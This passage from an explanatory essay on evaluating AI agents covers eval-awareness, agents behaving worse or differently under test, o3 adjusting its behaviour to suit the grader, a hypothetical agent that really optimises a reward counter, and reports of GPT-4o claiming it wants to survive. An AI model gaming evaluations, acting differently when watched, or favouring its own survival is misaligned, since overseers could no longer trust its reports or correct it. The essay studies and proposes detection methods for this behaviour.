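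Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI agents in safety tests with agents facing comparable decisions in real use. In the tests, an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it.

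This fits peralice's result, because the added line stated both that Fable 5.2 was in a test and what the test measured. An agent that wrongly thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would heed during real work. For the paperclip maker, a question about ducks would reveal the purpose of the test. It could say that it would never make ducks simply because that is plainly the right answer, and the developers would learn only that it knows the right answer.

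### When a model reasons about its own goals

Even an accurate report can go out of date. In 2025 Herd argued that a capable model may reason about its goals and conclude that they differ from what it had said. Herd's example is a future assistant that is helpful and honest, has no hidden aim, and works on long projects. Such work may lead it to question the user's instruction as well as its own subgoals, as in Lucassen and colleagues' hypothesis about stepping back. The model's most basic goals exist only implicitly in its trained weights, so it has to interpret them to work out what larger goal the instruction serves.

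Suppose the paperclip maker has always said it wants to make paperclips for its developers. After months of planning, it reviews its past decisions and notices that it always chose whatever the counter accepted. It may conclude that it had cared about the counter all along, and would just as willingly make ducks if the counter accepted them. Its earlier statement was sincere, and its new one might be no more accurate. But if the new one is wrong and the agent can keep notes and acts on it, the mistake could change its behaviour permanently.

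Herd also expects this kind of reflection to lead a model to questions that its training probably didn't cover, which might include how its values would apply if it ran the world. Herd cited reports that GPT-4o fairly often claimed, in long conversations, to be conscious and to want to survive. These reports are anecdotal, and a model may say such things because the conversation prompts it to.

One commenter replied that thinking about a goal is different from changing it. People can question whether they want to be thirsty, but they can't decide not to be. The commenter added that developers train models so heavily to follow instructions that a model might be unable to reason its way out of doing so. Herd answered that hunger strikers reason their way into overriding a basic drive, and some die for the goal they adopt. Hunger strikers still feel hungry, so both can be right. A model might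 keep its trained inclinations and still act against them because of a conclusion it had reached.

As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that directly tested what happens when models reason about their goals. Another commenter suggested giving a model slightly contradictory goals and watching whether it settles on one over very long contexts. If researchers also asked the model to state its goals at intervals, they could see whether its statements changed before its actions, after them, or not at all.

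### Checking reports against behaviour

Reports remain useful because they can clarify ambiguous behaviour, as the agents' written reasoning did after the July breach of Hugging Face. In the promise-breaking tests, o3 often stated its choice explicitly in its reasoning, which supports the interpretation that beliefs about the grader caused the change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are also checking new detection methods against the metagaming that models write down, while it is still legible.

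An admission is usually stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose that 10% of agents are brittle, and that when developers ask agents whether they would switch to another source of reward, 40% of the brittle ones and 2% of the others say yes. An agent that says yes then has a 69% chance of being brittle. An agent that says no still has a 6% chance, down from 10% before it was asked. Developers should therefore investigate every agent that says yes, without ruling out brittleness in the rest.

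These percentages are invented, but developers could measure real ones by asking an agent to predict its response to many alternative reward sources and then presenting each source to a saved copy. The results would show how far to trust the agent's predictions about similar temptations. Developers would also have reason to examine each wrong prediction. If an agent confidently and sincerely predicts that it won't switch to a new reward source, but its copy does, they have found brittle alignment before release.
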